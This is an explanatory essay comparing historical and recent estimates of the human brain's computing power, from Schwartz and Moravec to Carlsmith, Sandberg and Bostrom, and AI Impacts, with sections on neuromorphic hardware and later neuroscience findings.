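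The brain uses only about 20 watts, which is a common reason for copying it more closely, though a less decisive one than it sounds. Olin-Ammentorp divides the brain's power by a typical speaking rate of 200 words per minute and gets about 6 joules per word. Language models on Nvidia's data-centre chips now use less, but only by handling many requests together, which spreads the energy used to fetch the model's weights from memory across those requests. The brain is efficient while handling one conversation, and its synapses hold an estimated 59 to 590 terabytes, at least 200 times the memory of the largest of the 170 AI accelerators he surveyed. Any large advantage of brain-like hardware would probably come from keeping memory and computation together.

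### Neuromorphic chips in 2025 and 2026

Engineers call chips that imitate the nervous system neuromorphic. *IzhiRISC-V* (2025) traces the field to Mead's work in the 1980s, but notes that two of the field's most important chips, IBM's TrueNorth and Intel's Loihi, are digital. Many neuromorphic chips run networks whose units send spikes, and they save energy by computing only when a spike arrives.

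The largest systems are still much smaller than the brain. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) describes Intel's Hala Point, which has 1.15 billion artificial neurons on 1,152 chips, and China's Darwin Monkey, which has over two billion neurons and 100 billion synapses and draws about 2,000 watts. Darwin Monkey has about 2 percent as many neurons as Schwartz attributed to the brain, and a ten-thousandth as many synapses.

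Size is less of an obstacle than software, training and a shortage of suitable applications. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that these three problems hold back even the most advanced digital neuromorphic chips. Most neuromorphic processors run models trained on GPUs or other conventional hardware. The review describes large installations alongside Nvidia's chips in data centres as unlikely in the near term, and robots and low-power devices as a better fit. Even for spiking networks, GPUs have been the main computing resource in many applications, according to *Neuromorphic Computing* (2025).

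Brain-inspired hardware now has a small commercial market. Peddie (2026), in *Sparxity sells brain-inspired sparse AI systems*, reports that the German company Sparxity, formerly SpiNNcloud, says it has built 70,000 chips, deployed 12 racks and found 30 customers. In November 2026, Innatera opened a programme that lets developers buy its Pulsar chip for always-on sensors. Peddie (2026), in *Innatera opens Pulsar to sensor developers*, lists keyword recognition, presence detection and industrial monitoring among its uses. Sensors were the one area where Schwartz had expected neural analogies to help, so this part of his judgment has held up well. His broader doubt about neural net machines has also held for longer than any reasonable reading of "the near term".

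### What neuroscientists have found since

Schwartz expected "stunning new discoveries" from neuroscience itself within a decade, largely thanks to molecular biology. Researchers could make antibodies that stick to a particular protein, use them to mark every neuron that contained it, and then block the protein to see which function failed. He thought this would show much of what was still unknown about the types of neuron within "the next decade or two". He guessed that the brain might have hundreds, thousands or even tens of thousands of types.

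Cataloguing the brain's cell types took about 35 years, and researchers did it mainly by measuring gene activity in individual cells rather than by using antibodies. In December 2023, a team led by the Allen Institute in Seattle published an atlas of the whole mouse brain that sorted about four million cells into 5,322 clusters, most of them neuronal. A survey of the human brain published two months earlier found more than 3,000. The number of types depends on where researchers draw the boundaries, but a count in the thousands is well within Schwartz's range.

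Wiring maps have shown that connections in the brain are more selective than Schwartz's loose picture suggests. In April 2025, the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with more than 200,000 cells and about half a billion synapses, together with recordings from around 75,000 of its neurons. Neurons that respond to similar features connect to each other more often than their positions alone would predict, and many inhibitory neurons choose particular types of target. These patterns are still probabilistic, however, and don't show that a mammal's brain is wired as exactly as a chip. A growth rule can also produce rough connections that experience later refines, so the adult pattern doesn't show how precise the original wiring was.

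Researchers have completely mapped the fruit fly's brain. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* describes a 2024 Berkeley model that used the wiring of all 140,000 neurons. Simulated sugar signals produced activity that matched recordings from real flies reasonably well, though the researchers had to silence most of the virtual brain. Other researchers have put the fly's wiring on a neuromorphic chip (*Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, 2025). So brain-like hardware is beginning to serve neuroscience, the direction of influence Schwartz thought more promising.

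The human brain remains far less accessible. Researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons in 2024, but Schons notes that they had to guess the wiring from a coarse MRI scan and cut the number of synapses to about 600 per neuron. The electrodes of the 1980s could record perhaps five cells at a time, and today's optical methods can record about a million. But no one has yet recorded every neuron in any adult animal's brain. The closest anyone has come is recording about half of the 300 or so neurons in the worm *C. elegans* for a few minutes.

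## How does his figure compare with Moravec's and with those AI Impacts collected?

Schwartz's 10^18 operations per second is 10,000 times the 10^14 that Moravec gave in *Power and Presence* (1998) and 100,000 times the figure in Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988). Most later estimates lie between the two men's figures. Moravec was asking a different question, but this may explain less of the gap than one would expect, because much of it could come from the firing rate Schwartz assumed for neurons.

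### Moravec's estimate from the retina

Moravec had spent years programming robots to see, so he knew how much computing simple vision takes. For his functional estimate, he took a part of the nervous system whose job a program could already do, worked out how much computing the program needed, and scaled that up to the whole brain.

He chose the retina, which detects edges and movement before it sends signals to the brain. He reckoned that it handles about ten images per second, each with a million points, and that a robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement at one point. This gives

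10 images per second × 10^6 points × 100 instructions = 10^9 instructions per second.

Moravec put the retina's computing rate at 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times larger than the retina, so he multiplied by that factor and got 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain.

Moravec's earlier figures were lower. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalls that in the early 1970s he compared switching in the brain with switching in computer circuits and got about 10^12. AI researchers then had machines that ran at 10^6, and most of them thought his figure far too pessimistic. His adviser, John McCarthy, believed that existing computers were fast enough and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. By the mid-1980s Moravec was basing his estimates on the retina. For *Mind Children* he scaled up by the number of neurons, which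 gave 10^13. For his next book, *Robot*, he scaled up by volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got a figure ten times higher, 10^14.

Moravec thought that computer chess supported his result. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, about a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could use his brain for chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. This is weak support, since nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency. If the brain did 10^18 operations per second, the same match would imply an efficiency of about one in 300,000, which would be hard to rule out. According to Moravec, people do general-purpose calculation at less than one instruction per second, so the brain can be extremely inefficient at some tasks.

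### Why the two figures differ

Both men assumed about 100 billion neurons, so Moravec's 10^14 and Schwartz's 10^18 differ only in how much computing they allowed for each neuron. Schwartz allowed 10 million operations per second, based on ten operations at each of 10,000 synapses, 100 times a second. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998), a longer excerpt from the same chapter, Moravec calculates that his figure allows 1,000 instructions per neuron per second, which is less than one per synapse by Schwartz's count.

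Moravec accepted that this was probably too little to simulate a real neuron, which can send 1,000 finely timed pulses per second. His figure is for very efficient programs that imitate what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. In effect, he was estimating the computing rate needed for Schwartz's shortcut, in which a computer represents only the logic of the brain's activity.

But Schwartz's inputs also matter a great deal. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* gives 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses and an average of 0.1 to 2 spikes per second. If an emulation does Schwartz's ten operations only when a spike reaches a synapse, the total is

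1.8–3.2 × 10^14 synapses × 0.1–2 spikes per second × 10 operations = 1.8 × 10^14 to 6.4 × 10^15 operations per second.

This is only 2 to 64 times Moravec's figure, so newer estimates of synapses and spikes could close most of the gap without any of Moravec's shortcuts. But if updates run on a fixed clock, only the lower synapse count would reduce the result, which would still be 1,800 to 3,200 times Moravec's figure.

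### Estimates that count spikes

In *Brain limits* (1989), the computer scientist Ralph Merkle estimated the brain's computing rate by several methods. For one, he assumed 10^15 synapses, as Schwartz had, but only about ten impulses per second. Counting each impulse at a synapse as one operation, he got 10^16 operations per second. Scaling up from the retina gave him 10^12 to 10^14, and calculating how many impulses the brain's energy supply could support gave about 2 × 10^15.

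The most thorough study of the question is Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, was then working for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, and he consulted more than 30 experts. His "mechanistic method", which resembles Schwartz's, estimates how much computing a machine would need to model the brain's mechanisms closely enough to perform the same tasks. Carlsmith estimated that 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arrive at synapses each second and allowed 1 to 100 floating-point operations for each, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOPS. This range covers learning as well as standard signalling between neurons, and he doubted that the brain's other signalling processes would add much.

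Schwartz's figure of ten operations per synapse is in the middle of Carlsmith's range of 1 to 100, but the two differ over how often those operations happen. Schwartz's emulation updates synapses 10^17 times per second, which is 100 times Carlsmith's highest count of spikes per second and 10,000 times his lowest.

Overall, Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOPS would be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software, and he saw less than a 10 percent chance that it would take more than 10^21. Schwartz's figure is a thousand times the first number and a thousandth of the second. The higher number is based partly on physics. Under Landauer's principle, erasing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy, so the brain's energy supply limits how many bits it can erase per second. Carlsmith found such arguments persuasive but not conclusive.

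He gave less weight to functional estimates like Moravec's because nobody knows how much computing it would take to reproduce everything the retina does, and the rest of the brain may work differently. Some estimates based on newer neural-network models of retinal neurons are higher than his mechanistic range, though he considered them even weaker evidence.

Moravec's hardware forecast was still a good one. In *Mind Children* he expected a $10,000 computer to reach 10^13 operations per second by about 2020 or 2030. Carlsmith lists Nvidia's V100, a chip capable of about 10^14 FLOPS, at about $10,000 in 2020.

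### Emulating the brain in more detail

In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated how much computing a brain emulation would need at increasing levels of biological detail. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* gives their results for the three levels that participants in their workshop thought most plausible. The simplest treats the brain as a network of spiking neurons and needs 10^18 FLOPS, the same as Schwartz's figure. The next divides the neurons into about 10^15 small compartments, calculates the electrical state of each, and needs 10^22. The most detailed of the three also tracks about 100 chemicals in each of 10^16 compartments and needs 10^25.

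The exact match with Schwartz's figure seems to depend on a slip. For the spiking network, Sandberg and Bostrom assumed 10^15 connections, ten operations per update and 1,000 updates per second, which multiply to 10^19, but their table gives 10^18. Using their 10^11 neurons in place of the connections would give 10^15, so that doesn't explain the difference. For the two more detailed levels, the factors do multiply to the printed totals. Schwartz assumed 100 updates per second, not 1,000, so his calculation does come to 10^18.

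The slip doesn't matter much for Sandberg and Bostrom's forecasts, since they estimated that a tenfold increase in complexity adds only about five years. In any case, they projected that a $1 million supercomputer could run the spiking network by 2019, but the first machine that fast, Frontier, arrived in 2022 and cost hundreds of millions of dollars. In IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away*, Bostrom suggested that the cortex alone performs perhaps 10^16 or 10^18 operations per second, so he was still uncertain by a factor of 100.

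### What AI Impacts did

AI Impacts gives a range of 10^12 to 10^28 FLOPS for the brain. The group says it hasn't investigated the question in detail or substantially reviewed the literature since 2015. Most of the range comes from a table of earlier estimates, which the group copied from Sandberg and Bostrom without reviewing the estimates themselves, and it warns that some don't look credible. The highest, 10^28, assumes that the brain computes with microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells, whose parts switch state every nanosecond. Few neuroscientists accept this idea. Schwartz's figure falls inside the range, which is wide enough to include almost any number that anyone has seriously proposed.

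Another entry in the table, 1.2 × 10^18, should be about 10^21, so it does not independently support Schwartz's estimate, though it appears to. The entry assumes 10^15 compartments, each running standard equations for a neuron's voltage at 1,200 FLOPS. The 1,200 comes from a 2004 paper by Eugene Izhikevich, who was counting the operations needed to simulate one millisecond. Simulating a full second takes 1,000 times as many.

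AI Impacts also includes a newer functional estimate by Eric Drexler. He compared several AI programs with the parts of the brain that do similar tasks and concluded that the brain's basic functional capacity is below 10^15 FLOPS.

The group's own estimate starts from communication. TEPS, or traversed edges per second, measures how fast a computer passes information between its parts. In the test, the computer searches a large random network of points and links (edges), starting from one point and working outwards, and its score is the number of links it follows per second. A brain can't take this test, so AI Impacts counted each spike that crosses a synapse as one link:

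1.8–3.2 × 10^14 synapses × 0.1–2 spikes per second = 0.18–6.4 × 10^14 TEPS.

AI Impacts argues that the brain's communication is much easier to estimate than its computation, because spikes seem to carry most long-distance signals, while nobody knows in detail how the brain represents its computations. The estimate leaves out communication inside neurons and assumes that following one link is equivalent to sending one spike across a synapse. By this measure, computers had reached the bottom of the estimated range for the brain by 2014, when the Sequoia supercomputer at Livermore scored 0.23 × 10^14 traversed edges per second (TEPS).

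On Schwartz's assumptions, the brain would score 10^17 TEPS, about 160 to 5,600 times AI Impacts' estimate. His firing rate of 100 per second accounts for a factor of 50 to 1,000, and his higher synapse count accounts for the rest. His choice of 100 wasn't unusual. Bostrom used the same rate in a 1998 estimate of 10^17 operations per second, and AI Impacts quotes *MIT Technology Review* calling it typical.

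To convert TEPS into FLOPS, AI Impacts used eight supercomputers, which typically performed about 1.9 billion TEPS for every 10^12 FLOPS. At that ratio, the brain's TEPS correspond to between about 10^16 and 3.4 × 10^17 FLOPS. The top of this range is a third of Schwartz's figure, but the two calculations have little in common. The conversion allows about 530 operations for each spike at a synapse, while Schwartz allowed ten, and this largely makes up for the lower firing rate AI Impacts assumed. The 530 is how many operations those supercomputers could do in the time they took to follow one link. Nothing suggests that a synapse needs that many, and AI Impacts hasn't investigated whether the brain has a similar ratio.

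| Estimate | Method | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, *Mind Children* | Retina, scaled by number of neurons | 10^13 |
| Moravec, 1998 | Retina, scaled by volume | 10^14 |
| Drexler | AI programs compared with brain tasks | Below 10^15 |
| Merkle | Impulses at synapses | 10^16 |
| Carlsmith | Spikes at synapses, 1–100 operations each | 10^13 – 10^17 |
| AI Impacts | Converted from TEPS | 10^16 – 3.4 × 10^17 |
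| Schwartz | Every synapse, 100 updates per second | 10^18 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Spiking network | 10^18 (their factors give 10^19) |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Electrical state of compartments | 10^22 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Chemistry of compartments | 10^25 |

### Did anyone use Schwartz's figure?

AI Impacts doesn't name Schwartz in its pages on the brain's performance. His essay is also missing from Sandberg and Bostrom's reference list and from Carlsmith's.

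David Waltz used Schwartz's estimates in his own essay in the same issue of *Daedalus*. He rated the Connection Machine at 3.6 × 10^12 bits per second and wrote that it was about twenty million times too slow to match Schwartz's estimate for the brain. This implies a rate of about 7 × 10^19 bits per second for the brain, a number that doesn't appear in Schwartz's essay. Waltz also derived a total memory of 4 × 10^16 bytes from Schwartz's estimates, about twice the total in Schwartz's essay.

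Both numbers make sense if Waltz assumed 10^12 neurons, the higher count Schwartz allowed for. The brain would then have 10^16 synapses, and four bytes of short-term data at each would come to 4 × 10^16 bytes. The computing rate would be 10^19 operations per second, or 8 × 10^19 bits per second at eight bits per operation. Schwartz may have used the higher count in an early draft that Waltz saw. This is only a guess, and 10^18 operations per second on 64-bit numbers would also give roughly the right number of bits.

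Waltz, unlike Schwartz, gave a date for a computer as powerful as the brain. He set a budget of $20 million, the price of the most expensive supercomputers of the time. That would buy five Connection Machines, which together would be four million times too slow. If speeds rose a thousandfold every ten years, as the Pentagon's Strategic Computing programme intended, a $20 million computer would match the brain's processing power by 2012. Enough memory would have cost $20 trillion at the time, but prices were falling tenfold every five years, so the cost would reach $20 million after thirty years, in about 2017. Waltz was too optimistic about processing, since Frontier arrived ten years after his date and cost far more than his budget.

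AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* includes Waltz's essay as predicting human-level hardware in 2017 and human-level AI perhaps twenty years later. The entry doesn't mention Schwartz, although the 2017 date depends on his memory estimate. It also makes Waltz sound more confident than he was. He expected the work on software and on understanding the mind to last well beyond 2017. He gave twenty years as the time a finished machine might need to learn what an adult knows, and he thought it would probably take more than one attempt.

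Schwartz's essay wouldn't qualify for the list or for AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, because both include only claims about when human-level AI will exist.
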